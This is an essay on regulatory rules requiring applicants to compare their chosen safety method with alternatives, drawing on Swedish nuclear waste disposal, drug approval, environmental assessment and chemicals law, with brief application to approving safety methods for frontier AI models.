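# Requiring a Comparison of Alternatives Before a Safety Method Is Approved: Nuclear Waste, Medicines, Environmental Assessment and AI

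## What a comparison-of-alternatives requirement is

A comparison-of-alternatives requirement is a rule under which a regulator will not approve a way of managing a hazard until the applicant has explained in writing how it compares with other ways of achieving the same goal. Sweden has such a rule for nuclear waste. Jonas Ebbesson, a professor of environmental law, told a 2006 seminar that a company that wants to bury the country's spent reactor fuel must justify its chosen method and explain why it did not choose the others. His remarks are recorded in *Kärnavfall* (2006), by KASAM, the Swedish state's council on nuclear waste. The United States has no comparable requirement for companies that want to sell new drugs. Brennan (2019) reported in *EMA Officials Debate Going Beyond Safe and Effective Determinations for New Drugs* that American and European regulators ask whether a drug's benefits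 outweigh its risks, but that neither considers whether it is better than the drugs already on the market.

Both countries use approval regulation here, which means nobody may begin until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and given permission. They differ in what the evidence has to show. The drug must meet a fixed standard, a criterion that a proposal passes or fails regardless of the alternatives. The repository must meet fixed standards too, but the applicant must also provide an alternatives analysis, a written comparison of the proposed method with other ways of reaching the same end, with reasons for the choice.

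### The technology and the method that makes it safe

Approving a hazardous technology is a separate decision from approving the means of keeping it acceptable, but a Swedish law of 1977 tied the two together. According to *Choice of method* (2010), which the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB) wrote to support its licence applications, reactor owners could not load fuel into new reactors until they had shown where and how the resulting waste could be disposed of in an "absolutely safe" way. The test was absolute, so owners did not have to show that their disposal plan was better than the alternatives.

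From here on, a "safety method" is a means proposed for keeping a hazard acceptable. Examples include a repository design, a way of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model to refuse dangerous requests, and a way of monitoring the model for misbehaviour once people are using it. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. A regulator that permitted the release of a frontier model would be approving a technology, and it could ask separately about the methods the developer relies on to keep the model safe.

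In several industries, the evidence for such a method takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The author may compare the method with rival methods but is not required to, because the author only has to show that the system is safe enough in that setting.

### Four strengths of the duty

Rules that mention alternatives require very different amounts of work. The lightest duty is only to describe the alternatives. One clause of Miljö- och energidepartementet's *Miljöbedömningsförordning* (2017), the Swedish environment ministry's ordinance on environmental assessment, comes close to this. Under it, a county board can call for an account of other ways to achieve the same purpose, but the clause does not require reasons or a ranking.

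A more demanding duty is to compare the alternatives on common criteria, which readers can then use to judge every option. Annex IV of the European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, *Information referred to in Article 5(1)* (2020), requires the developer to describe the reasonable alternatives it has studied and give the main reasons for its choice, "including a comparison of the environmental effects".

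A duty to give reasons goes further, because it commits the applicant to an explanation that others can challenge. Under the Swedish ordinance, the applicant must give reasons, with regard to environmental effects, for its choice of design, site, technique, size, scope and protective measures. Ebbesson also wanted reasons for rejecting alternatives, such as whether the waste company had dropped a site because the bedrock was worse there or because local opinion was against it.

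A developer can give reasons for rejecting alternatives without judging them all by the same criteria, so these duties do not fall into a strict order. SKB's summary of the disposal options it rejected gives a different reason for nearly every one. Dumping at sea violates international agreements. Launching the waste into space is expensive and risky, while monitored storage leaves later generations responsible for the waste. Transmutation, which converts long-lived radioactive substances into shorter-lived ones, needs extensive research and new reactors that would have to run for more than a century. A treaty violation is presumably a decisive reason, but a reader could not rank the options from this list because no single criterion is applied to all of them. SKB then compared its preferred method with its main rival in more detail, and an adequate analysis probably needs both the reasons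 for rejecting options and this kind of detailed comparison.

In its strongest form, the requirement obliges the regulator to refuse a proposal if a better alternative exists. EU chemicals law does this for some of the most hazardous substances. On one of the routes to authorisation, a company's application fails if a suitable alternative is available. Swedish radiation protection rules have a milder requirement to use the "best available technique", which SKB paraphrases as the most effective measure available for limiting releases and their harmful effects that does not entail unreasonable costs. Both rules limit which alternatives count, by suitability, availability or cost, and much of the argument in a real case will be about those conditions.

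### Making the comparison and being bound by it

The duties to describe alternatives, compare them and give reasons are procedural. The applicant must make the comparison, but the regulator may approve the proposal whatever the result. A duty to refuse a proposal if there is a better alternative is substantive, because the regulator must follow the result of the comparison.

The best-known procedural duty is in the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969. It requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major actions, including permits, and to consider reasonable alternatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains that agencies need not choose the alternative that protects the environment most. The Supreme Court has said that the Act "merely prohibits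 uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". In 2025 the White House council that oversees NEPA withdrew its government-wide regulations and left the detail to individual agencies, but the statute itself still requires them to consider alternatives.

A procedural duty still has force. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts typically nullify an agency's action if the agency did no review at all. If the agency did the review, a judge asks whether it acted and explained itself reasonably, and does not substitute his or her own judgment. The practical difference from a substantive duty is that an agency that loses on procedure can write a better comparison and reach the same decision.

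One project can face every kind of test at once, as the Swedish repository does. The requirements SKB listed in 2010 included a fixed limit on the annual risk of harm after closure, which may not exceed one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. Another requirement was to use the best available technique, and a method could meet the risk limit without meeting this requirement. An account of alternatives is required in addition to both. Ebbesson separated this account from the conditions for a permit, but added that the two are connected because the permit criteria influence what the comparison has to cover.

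### What counts as an alternative

Alternatives arise at several levels, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them. The EU annex mentions project design, technology, location, size and scale. SKB complained that people often speak of "alternative methods" without making clear whether they mean different strategies or different versions of one strategy, and it sorted the options for spent fuel into four layers:

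- A principle is the basic approach, such as isolating the waste from people, or diluting it until it is harmless.
- A strategy is a technical way of applying the principle, such as burial in rock or storage under permanent watch.
- A system is a set of facilities that carries out the strategy. SKB's own, called KBS-3, puts the fuel in copper canisters about 500 metres down in crystalline rock; a rival system would use boreholes several kilometres deep.
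- A variant is a difference of design within a system, such as standing the canisters upright or laying them flat.

There is also the choice of site. An applicant who compares upright canisters with flat ones has literally compared alternatives, but has not considered whether to bury the fuel at all. A rule that does not specify the level of comparison therefore lets the applicant choose one at which little is at stake.

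A comparison of alternatives can also include the option of not going ahead, which Swedish practice calls the zero alternative. The applicant describes this option so that others can compare the proposal with it. Ebbesson called the description obligatory and saw it as a basis for judging how urgently society needs the facility. The Swedish parliament rewrote the relevant chapter in 2017. Under the amending act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i miljöbalken* (2017), the applicant must describe present environmental conditions and how they are likely to develop if the project does not start.

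The zero alternative, not going ahead, is harder to define for a safety method than for a bridge or a factory. Sweden's spent fuel already exists, so without a repository it stays in the interim store, and the zero alternative is the same hazard under different management. Where the technology is not yet in use, "not going ahead" can mean either using the technology without the proposed safety method or not using the technology at all. Almost any method looks good compared with the first option, but far fewer do compared with the second, so an analysis that doesn't specify which baseline it uses can make a weak method look strong.

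Which alternatives to consider also depends on the purpose of looking for them. Rolf Sandström, a former member of KASAM, distinguished three purposes at the 2006 seminar. Someone may find the proposed method unsatisfactory and want a substantially better one, accept it but want a fallback in case a decisive weakness turns up, or simply want other methods to compare it with. A fallback has to be developed far enough that it could replace the proposed method, but an option can be useful for comparison even if nobody will ever build it.

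### Who draws up the list, and how long it must be

The EU annex refers to alternatives "studied by the developer", which on its face lets the developer choose the list, though it gains the most from a short one. Swedish law also has the applicant prepare the environmental statement, but only after consulting the county board, the supervisory authority, municipalities and the affected public. The board must work towards a statement with the scope and detail that the permit decision needs. If the applicant asks for the board's view on scope and detail, the board must give it, but the view is not binding. In the United States, the federal agency in charge is responsible for the analysis, even when the project is the agency's own.

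Third parties mostly act as critics who ask for additions. SKB wrote its comparison with deep boreholes after the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority and others asked for one, and the idea of storing the fuel under supervision for thousands of years came up in outside reviews of the company's research programme.

The people who set the criteria have at least as much influence as those who list the alternatives. Sandström set out KASAM's working assumptions: the repository should lie within Sweden, rely on several barriers, meet high standards of radiation protection, need no long-term supervision after closure, and take account of cost. The supervision condition alone rules out monitored storage before any comparison begins. That exclusion may well be right, since Swedish nuclear law demands safety without monitoring or maintenance.

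Ebbesson found only one short phrase in the Swedish code, as it then stood, on how much detail an applicant must provide. It said, in effect, that the account must be as detailed as the nature and scope of the activity require. The same code covers petrol stations, dry cleaners and nuclear repositories, and he read the phrase as demanding more from more dangerous activities. An applicant may sometimes leave out an option because studying it would cost an unreasonable amount, but he would not accept that excuse for a facility whose effects last hundreds of thousands of years. Other countries also have difficulty defining which alternatives must be studied. Polish rules on environmental reports refer to a "reasonable alternative", and *What is a “reasonable alternative” for a development project?*, a law-firm article published by In Principle, identifies this as the notion that raises the most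 doubts.

### Where five fields stand

The table lists the duties from weakest to strongest. ALARP, a principle of British safety law, stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and requires the operator to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. It fits the scale imperfectly because the operator usually considers the next safety measure for the same plant and may never look at a wholly different method.

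| Field | What the rule demands | Strength of duty | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US and EU approval) | Benefits that outweigh risks | No duty to compare with existing drugs | There is no required comparison |
| Environmental assessment (US and EU) | An analysis of reasonable alternatives; in the EU, also the main reasons for the choice | Compare; give reasons | No |
| Nuclear waste (Sweden) | An account of alternatives with reasons, and the best available technique | Give reasons, with an element of refusal | In part |
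| ALARP (Britain) | Every further risk reduction whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | Refusal, within limits of cost | Yes |
| Chemicals (EU authorisation) | On one route, proof that no suitable alternative is available | Refusal | Yes, on that route |

People who agree that a regulator should approve safety methods can still disagree about which row of the table to copy. Some would require a comparison before every approval, arguing that an applicant who never has to examine rival methods has little reason to find out whether one of them is safer. Others would have the regulator judge the proposed method alone against a fixed standard, arguing that the public needs a method that is safe enough and is harmed by every delay in getting it. A middle position would require a comparison only where no fixed standard can settle the matter, because nobody can yet say how safe is safe enough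 or nobody can measure whether a method is that safe.

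## The case for requiring a comparison before approval

Mary O'Brien, an American botanist, wrote a book making the case for comparison. She spent most of the 1980s working for a coalition that promoted alternatives to pesticides, and came to hate risk assessment, the practice of estimating how much harm a substance or activity will do and deciding whether that is acceptable. O'Brien (1993) wrote in *Risk Assessment in the Northern Rockies* that its whole point is to determine "how much damage people will be permitted to do in the world", whereas she wanted regulators to work out how little damage people could do.

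One of her examples was a mill that used chlorine to whiten cardboard. A risk assessor may ask whether fish at the end of the mill's nine-mile "mixing zone" can still reproduce, but risk assessment doesn't require anyone to consider whether the cardboard has to be white.

O'Brien also doubted that assessors could answer their own question. They may know what one chemical does to healthy, genetically uniform laboratory rats, but they generally don't know whether it damages the nerves of infants or harms people who are already ill. They study chemicals one at a time, although people are exposed to mixtures. They also decide for other people how much risk is acceptable, which she considered both morally wrong and a scientific mistake.

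O'Brien's book, *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (2000), proposed "alternatives assessment" as the replacement. In a review, Johnson (2001) summarised the rule as examining two or more options for a decision and choosing the least damaging. He quoted her principle that "no risk is acceptable if there are better alternatives". Peter Montague, who credited O'Brien with his main ideas, had put it more strongly in *Making Good Decisions* (Rachel's Environment & Health Weekly, 1995): "No risk is acceptable if it is avoidable." The publisher's synopsis, which the bookseller Blackwell's reprints, is softer, calling damage unacceptable if there are "reasonable alternatives".

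These are three different rules. Almost every risk can be avoided by giving up the activity, so Montague's version, taken literally, would forbid most of industry. O'Brien conceded that society has to permit some hazardous activities. If the rule uses "better" or "reasonable", most of the dispute is about what that word means, as it is with "suitable" in EU chemicals law. Later work treated alternatives as one part of the decision. Ashford (2002), in *Implementing A Precautionary Approach in Decisions Affecting Health, Safety, and the Environment*, considered technology alternatives and trade-off analysis alongside risk.

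O'Brien's principle would support the strongest duty, under which the regulator must refuse a proposal if a better option exists. A duty only to compare options is much easier to justify. It requires some reason to think that a regulator who sees only one option will sometimes approve the wrong one, and that a comparison from the applicant before approval would help.

### What a pass mark leaves out

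Suppose a regulator approves any method that fails less than 5% of the time. A method that fails 4% of the time would pass, as would one that fails 0.1% of the time, and the regulator could approve the first without learning that the second exists. Critics make the same argument when they call for new drugs to be tested against existing ones.

The argument assumes that methods meeting the standard differ considerably in safety, that the extra safety is worth what must be given up for it, and that somebody can find out which method is safer. If the standard is already close to the best achievable, there is little improvement left to find. Otherwise, the value of a comparison depends on what a study could find, as a small calculation shows.

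Suppose a failure causes a loss of 100, in any unit. Method A fails with probability 4%, so its expected loss is 4. Method B is less well understood. Its failure probability is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, so its expected loss is 5. Anyone who has to choose today should pick A.

Now suppose that a study would establish B's true failure rate. Half the time the answer is 1%, the chooser switches to B, and the expected loss is 1. Half the time the answer is 9%, and the chooser stays with A at 4. Before the study begins, the expected loss is therefore:

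0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

This is 1.5 less than the loss without the study, so the study is worth up to 1.5, even though B looks worse than A on present evidence. The 1.5 is the chance that the study changes the choice (one half) multiplied by the reduction in loss if it does (3).

So a study has no value if it cannot change the choice. If B's failure rate were either 5% or 9%, A would be the better choice whatever the result. If everyone already knew that B failed 5% of the time, there would be nothing to learn. The study also has no value if the developer has committed to A and nobody will make it switch, or if B could not be ready in time.

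An unreliable study can be worthless too. Suppose it gives the right answer about B with probability *q*. After a favourable report, B's expected loss is 9 − 8*q*, which is below A's loss of 4 only if *q* is above 0.625. A study that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.7, but one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because a sensible chooser would stay with A whatever the result.

A written comparison alone therefore seems less useful than its advocates hope. An applicant who honestly reported today's estimates would give a loss of 4 for A and 5 for B, and would recommend A. The gain of 1.5 comes from learning more about B, which usually costs far more than writing a document. That gain must also outweigh any losses from delay, which is the first objection defenders of fixed standards raise.

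But the same numbers are also a good reason to require the study by law. An applicant that would bear the whole cost of a failure would pay for a worthwhile study without being told to. One that would bear only a fifth of the cost values the study at 0.3, so it will not pay 0.5 for it, even though society as a whole would come out ahead by 1. And if redesigning its project around B would cost the applicant more than 0.6, it would stick with A even after a result favouring B, so the study would be worth nothing to it.

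This is a reason to make applicants pay for the comparison, but not to make each of them carry it out. If ten developers all propose method A, a single study of B can inform all ten decisions, and the regulator could commission it and charge the developers a fee. A pass mark is also still needed, since the better of two methods may still be bad. Johnson, a research scientist at New Jersey's environment department, noted that many citizens want to know whether something is safe and will not be content to hear that it is the least damaging option available.

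Johnson mainly objected that O'Brien's criticisms of risk assessment apply equally to her own proposal. Somebody still has to estimate what each option will do, with the same gaps in the evidence, and she included risk assessment as one of the steps. He also thought she made the better choice look too obvious. Removing asbestos and steam-cleaning beaches after an oil spill both looked like improvements, but both have often done more harm than the original problem. Some promising alternatives turn out to be the 9% kind in the example. He still expected that considering more than one option would, on balance, improve decisions, and he thought risk assessment works best when it estimates relative risk. This supports comparison, because an error that inflates both estimates by the same proportion doesn't change their ranking.

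### Who chooses the options

Montague described how some American towns decided to burn their rubbish. Lawyers, bankers, company officers and elected officials chose an incinerator, often without asking the public. A risk assessor then showed that it would harm "only" one in a million people nearby, and officials declared it acceptable. Montague would have started from the problem of solid waste. The town could then have considered recycling, separating out the toxic materials and burying the rest, or banning products that nobody can dispose of safely, such as batteries containing mercury. He would have applied risk assessment to each option.

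On this view, the applicant makes the important choice, which method to propose, before the regulator is involved and with its own interests in mind. The regulator can then only approve or reject that method.

There is some evidence that organisations settle on a solution early. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) examined 356 decisions in medium and large organisations in the United States and Canada, mostly by interviewing the managers involved. In 223 of them, the managers explored a solution they already had instead of searching for others. One manufacturer of air conditioners spent eight years on a solar heat pump because nobody could find a suitable material for one of its parts, and the chief executive never asked for a design without that part. Some managers used an opportunity to bring out a self-serving idea and then put resources into justifying it. These were ordinary business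 decisions about things like equipment and pricing, so they don't show how common the habit is among applicants for safety permits.

However, if the problem is that the applicant controls the options, requiring the applicant to write the comparison doesn't solve it. The applicant can choose weak alternatives. It may also be able to influence the verdict without saying anything false, through its choice of which options to list. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports experiments in which adding a third option changed how people's preferences shifted between judging options alone and judging them together. Johnson thought attempts to steer the result were "almost guaranteed" in alternatives assessment, because there are more variables to adjust than in a risk assessment and more parties to adjust them.

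The argument therefore supports a list of alternatives that the applicant does not control. The regulator could set the list, or outsiders could have a right to add to it. The applicant would still have to supply much of the information, because it knows its own method and costs best. Sweden takes a weak step in this direction by requiring applicants to consult before they write the environmental statement.

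### Judging an option alone and beside others

Even an honest regulator with a good file may misjudge a method it sees in isolation. The evidence for this comes from psychology. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. When separate groups saw only one dictionary each, they offered more for the smaller, clean one. The difference between the separate groups was modest and could have been chance, but the reversal in preference between seeing both dictionaries and seeing only one was statistically strong.

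Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate without a point of reference. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Someone judging one option alone therefore relies on the quality that is easy to evaluate, and gives the other its proper weight only when there is something to compare it with.

He tested the idea by predicting a reversal. Another 112 students set salaries for two candidates for a programming job. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the language the job required. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs meant. They gave the candidate with better grades a higher salary when they judged the two separately, but gave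 the more experienced candidate slightly more when they judged them together.

Hsee (1998) found that people who judged sets of dinnerware separately preferred a set of 24 intact pieces to one with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw the two sets side by side, they preferred the larger one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies of this kind and found that preferences shifted systematically between the two ways of judging.

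A regulator with no point of reference could be in the position of the student with one dictionary. An engineer who reads that a barrier will last for so many thousand years, but doesn't know whether that is good for a barrier of its type, may give more weight to whether the application is complete and well organised. Hsee's study is limited evidence for this, because his subjects were students making hypothetical choices about unfamiliar things, and a regulator that has assessed fifty barriers already has a point of reference. Hsee also reported that he could make the reversal appear or disappear by changing how easy each quality was to evaluate. A regulator might therefore get much of the benefit from a table of typical values for the industry, without a full comparison in every application.

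Judgments made side by side may differ from separate judgments without being better. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either way of judging is reliable. Conversable Economist (2018), a blog that discussed his article, describes a choice between a charitable cause that helps dolphins and one that helps people. Donors get more satisfaction from helping dolphins when they see each cause alone, but favor helping people when they see the two together. Sunstein rejects the general conclusion that the joint judgment is truer because it uses more information. A side-by-side comparison can make a difference look important merely by drawing attention to it. For example, comparing two safety methods may highlight a small difference in a test score that has little to do with how either will perform in use.

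Nutt's data on real decisions seem to favour comparison. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than a fifth of the cases he studied, and when they did, the success rate was 70% instead of 56%. However, "success" mainly meant that the organisation adopted the decision and was still using it two years later. A merger, for example, counted as a success if the companies completed it. Nutt found that decisions that stayed in use also tended to score higher on value, so continued use is some evidence of a good decision, but a hazardous method can also stay in use for a long time.

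Managers were also not assigned at random to consider one option or several. Those who considered several may have been more careful or under less pressure. They also chose to compare options, and managers who do so because a rule requires it may be less curious. One advantage Nutt claimed for having several options is that they let managers demonstrate the merits of the course they already prefer. This is awkward for a regulator, because some of the rise from 56% to 70% could reflect better persuasion rather than better choices.

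### Early choices that are hard to reverse

Lock-in is a reason to compare alternatives before approval. If a technology improves or becomes cheaper as more people use it, an early lead tends to grow, and the leader may not be the best design. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, illustrated it with the light water reactor, the design that most nuclear power stations use. He wrote that light water is considered inferior to other technologies and that it dominates the market largely because of its early adoption and heavy development.

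In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed set to dominate rather than light-water reactors, according to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post, blames commercial, institutional and regulatory causes for the persistence of light water and claims that it blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* similarly claims that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. These claims are hard to check, partly because lock-in keeps the losing designs from gaining the operating experience that would show how safe they are.

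If a regulator's approval helps to create a lead of this kind, the regulator seems to have a reason to compare methods while switching is still cheap. But the history of reactors does not show that requiring applicants to make the comparison would have helped. Governments played a leading role in developing fission reactors, and NEI Magazine, following Cowan, attributes the choice of light water largely to factors other than the technology itself. By the time an electricity company applied for permission to build, light water might already have had the lead, and an honest comparison could have favoured it.

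A comparison of methods as they stand today tends to favour whichever method people have already practised. In the earlier example, suppose that experience lowers method A's failure rate from 4% to 1% while nobody uses B. A study of B is then worth nothing to the next applicant, because B can at best equal A. This holds even if the same amount of experience would have lowered B's rate to 0.1%.

So lock-in is a reason for whoever pays for early development to compare methods, and to keep developing at least one alternative long enough to learn something about it. That costs much more than adding a chapter to a permit application. A regulator could also reduce the risk of lock-in by granting permits for a limited period, so that it can reconsider the method when better evidence is available.

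### Giving outsiders something to contest

O'Brien and Montague both thought that risk assessment excludes the public. Montague wrote that most people cannot follow the mathematics and so cannot take part. But a resident who cannot check a cancer estimate may know a good deal about recycling, or about what the town would accept. Gros, in another review of *Making Better Environmental Decisions*, concluded from the book that authorities very rarely consider or adopt greener alternatives without active public support. In Sweden, environmental groups have used the argument over alternatives to press for deep boreholes.

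This works only if outsiders have knowledge or values that the applicant's experts lack, the applicant's reasons are public and specific enough to dispute, and someone with power over the decision has to respond. American environmental law meets the last condition through the courts.

Johnson favoured more public involvement but thought O'Brien made it sound too simple. He argued that people can absorb only so much information, and that beyond a certain point they do not use it rationally. Officials and citizens both resist stating painful trade-offs openly, which a good comparison would force them to do. He also asked who had authorised the people who take part to speak for everyone else. If local activists win a more thorough clean-up of their wetland, taxpayers elsewhere may pay for it, and may lose the chance to reduce a risk that matters more to them. He also pointed out that comparing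 alternatives can delay a protective measure, just as arguing over risk estimates can delay a restriction on a polluter.

Those are reasons to limit how long the argument can last and to decide in advance whose objections count, but having the comparison in writing before the regulator decides is still an advantage. Until then, the applicant has to answer questions to get its permit. Once it has the permit and has started to build, an objector who finds a better method is asking it to write off money already spent. This is a stronger argument for acting before approval than any drawn from psychology or the history of reactors. It does not settle who should write the comparison, since outsiders can challenge an agency's reasons as readily as a company's. The case for having the applicant write it is mainly practical, because the applicant holds most of the information about its own method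 and has a strong incentive to hand it over while waiting for a permit.

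## The case for judging one method against a fixed standard

A company waiting for a permit must answer the regulator's questions, and each one can add to the wait. Supporters of threshold approval want the regulator to ask only whether the proposed method meets the standard.

English planning law broadly lets owners develop land in any way that is acceptable for planning purposes, according to Estates Gazette's *Alternative sites as a material consideration in the determination of planning applications*. It does not normally justify a refusal on the ground that the same development would be "even more acceptable" elsewhere. In a ruling reproduced by Landmark Chambers, a group of barristers, the judge saw nothing "inherently illogical or unlawful" in accepting a scheme when someone could devise a better one. The judge added that sending the developer away to improve the scheme can do the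 public some harm through delay and uncertainty.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar view of medicines. Some manufacturers had complained that it made new products outperform approved ones. The agency replied in its *Statement Regarding the Demonstrations of Effectiveness of Human Drug Products and Devices* (1995) that it reviews products "on their merits". Companies usually show that a drug works by testing it against a placebo. The FDA considers how good the existing treatments are when it weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but in most cases it does not require a trial against them.

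### A limit as a decision already made

Setting a limit means deciding in advance how much risk is worth accepting. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat an individual member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million.

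Suppose a regulator refuses a method that meets the safety limit because another method would do better. If the limit is right, the regulator has in effect tightened it for one applicant. A regulator who thinks the limit is too loose should tighten it for everybody, in public. With a fixed limit, engineers also know what to aim at before they spend ten years on a design. If only the best method can be approved, those ten years can be wasted when a rival presents a better one a month before the decision.

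Koessler and colleagues make two arguments about AI companies that also apply more widely. A company that has committed to a risk limit finds it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it ended up with is acceptable. It can also choose how to meet the limit, so it gains if it finds a cheaper or more effective method.

Even with a fixed limit, a British nuclear operator still has to make comparisons, though narrow ones. The ALARP principle applies to risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, a range that spans a factor of 100.

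### The cost of waiting

A comparison delays the new method even if it is the best one, and people continue to rely on the old method in the meantime.

In the earlier example, method A had an expected loss of 4, and a study of its rival was worth 1.5. If those are yearly figures and the existing method has an expected loss of 10 a year, a regulator that approves nothing until a year-long study is complete adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the expected loss. The study then reduces the expected loss by 1.5 a year, so it takes four years of use to make up for the wait. The wait is therefore worthwhile for a method that people will use for decades, but not for one that engineers expect to replace in two or three years.

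The regulator could do better than either by approving A at once and ordering the study to run alongside it. Nobody has to wait for A, and the saving of 1.5 a year is still available when the result comes in. This is probably the best argument for threshold approval, but it depends on switching being easy and on somebody having the power to order it. A company that already has a permit has less reason to finish the study, let alone act on it.

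The argument also assumes that waiting leaves something worse in place. That is true for patients who have no good treatment, but much less true of spent nuclear fuel in a well-run interim store, at least over a few years. If a technology is not yet in use, waiting postpones its dangers along with its benefits.

### What a regulator is able to judge

An application contains evidence on one method, supplied by the company that knows that method best. Evidence on a rival method may belong to another company or may not exist. Even when evidence on both is available, ranking two methods is harder than passing or failing one, because two good methods usually differ less from each other than either does from doing nothing. Suppose that 10% of systems fail without protection, 4% fail with one method and 3% fail with another. Telling the two methods apart takes roughly twenty times as many observations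 as telling the 4% method from no protection, which is why critics of compulsory drug comparisons emphasize the size of the trials.

Ranking designs also requires deciding how much weight to give each group's risk. One repository design may be riskier for the miners who dig it, and another for the people who live above it in ten thousand years. With a separate limit for each group, a regulator can pass both designs without weighing the risk to miners against the risk to future residents. Whoever set the limits had to make some such judgement, but only once for all applicants.

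Requiring companies to compare a new drug with alternatives might make it harder to tell whether the drug is safe and effective at all. In *The FDA Should Not Mandate Comparative-Effectiveness Trials*, Scott Gottlieb reported that senior FDA staff had quietly opposed such a requirement because they feared it would push companies towards trial designs with this problem. Gottlieb, then a physician at a Washington think tank, did not name the officials, and he disclosed that he consulted for drug makers and invested in them. The worry is still reasonable, since a company that can afford only one large trial has to choose what to test its drug against.

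Regulators can still compare methods. Gottlieb himself noted that the FDA typically requires evidence that a new antibiotic is as good as existing ones. A regulator also needs some idea of what the available methods can achieve before it can set a sensible limit. The objection is therefore stronger against requiring a comparison in every application than against making a single comparison when the regulator writes the standard.

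The case for a fixed standard is stronger when the rival methods are little more than ideas. A cautious regulator will mark an idea down for the missing evidence, so the best-studied method wins by default and the comparison changes nothing. A hopeful regulator may overrate the idea because an untried design has no record of accidents or cost overruns. If the applicant's own method is the new one, the method already in use wins by default. A fixed standard requires evidence only about the new method.

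### Keeping more than one approved method

If regulators approve only the best method and a defect turns up later, there is no other approved method to switch to. Suppose each of two methods has a 10% chance of a defect serious enough to force its withdrawal. Approving only one leaves a 10% chance of ending up with none. Approving both reduces that chance to 1% if the defects are unrelated, or to about 5% if half of each method's 10% comes from a weakness they share. A second method is therefore most useful when it works on a different principle, and adds almost nothing if it is a near copy of the first.

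A second method can be worth approving even if it is worse on average. The FDA approved atovaquone, a drug for a type of pneumonia that affects people with AIDS, although it had proved less effective than the standard treatment in a broad group of patients. The standard treatment was not an option for patients who could not tolerate it. Gottlieb argued that patients often try several similar antidepressants or blood pressure medicines before they find one that suits them, so a doctor may care less about which drug is best overall than about having several that work differently.

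The FDA applied the same policy to drugs it approves based on animal studies. Pink Sheet's *FDA Animal Efficacy Rule Drops Superiority Requirement For New Agents* reported that the final rule allows more than one drug for the same use without requiring a clear demonstration that the new one is superior.

These objections apply to approving only the best method, not to asking the applicant for a comparison. A comparison might even help by identifying a second method whose weaknesses differ from those of the first.

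### A challenge with no natural limit

A court can check a method against a numerical limit, but it has no definite test for whether enough alternatives were considered, because an opponent can always suggest another.

In the 1970s an American appeals court faulted the federal nuclear regulator for how it dismissed energy conservation as an alternative to a new power station. The regulator had objected that "energy conservation", taken literally, covers "a virtually limitless range of possible actions and developments". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *Vermont Yankee* (1978). It noted that the regulator had finished its environmental statement more than a year before federal guidelines first suggested considering conservation, and that the group urging conservation had barely taken part when invited to explain its argument.

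The justices accepted that the word "alternatives" is "not self-defining", but said it must "be bounded by some notion of feasibility" and that an agency need not search for every possible option. They also let the regulator require anyone proposing an alternative to say enough to make reasonable people look further. Congress wrote a similar limit into NEPA in 2023, telling agencies to study a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the project's purpose.

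Critics think the problem persists despite these limits. Thomas, Howe and colleagues (2026), in *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?*, quote a federal judge, Karen Henderson, who wrote that environmental groups rarely win their lawsuits but benefit anyway because "delay is the coin of the realm". These critics are practising lawyers, and they complain about environmental review as a whole, which often takes years. The 2025 Supreme Court decision they welcome was about how far an agency must trace a railway's effects on oil drilling and refining, and had little to do with alternatives. They give good reason to think an open-ended duty invites litigation, but they don't show how much of that litigation results from the requirement to consider alternatives.

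A duty to compare alternatives can also keep a hazard in use, if the duty falls on the regulator trying to restrict it. In 1989, after ten years' work, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all uses of asbestos. The law required it to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection, and manufacturers sued. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court overturned the ban, partly because the agency had compared only a world without asbestos manufacture with a world with no further regulation. The EPA had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had not calculated the costs and benefits of milder measures, so the judges held that it had not ruled out an "intermediate state of regulation" better than both.

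Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, writes that after this defeat the EPA did not try to ban another chemical already on the market under the same section of the law; Congress rewrote that section in 2016. Drawing on the agency's archives, she disputes the conclusion many people reached, that the law's demands were impossible to meet. She argues that the EPA could have justified the ban by using information it already had to put figures on health benefits it left uncounted. If she is right, the asbestos case shows that opponents will exploit a duty to compare, but it does not show that a competent agency cannot meet that duty.

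### When nobody can tell whether a method passes

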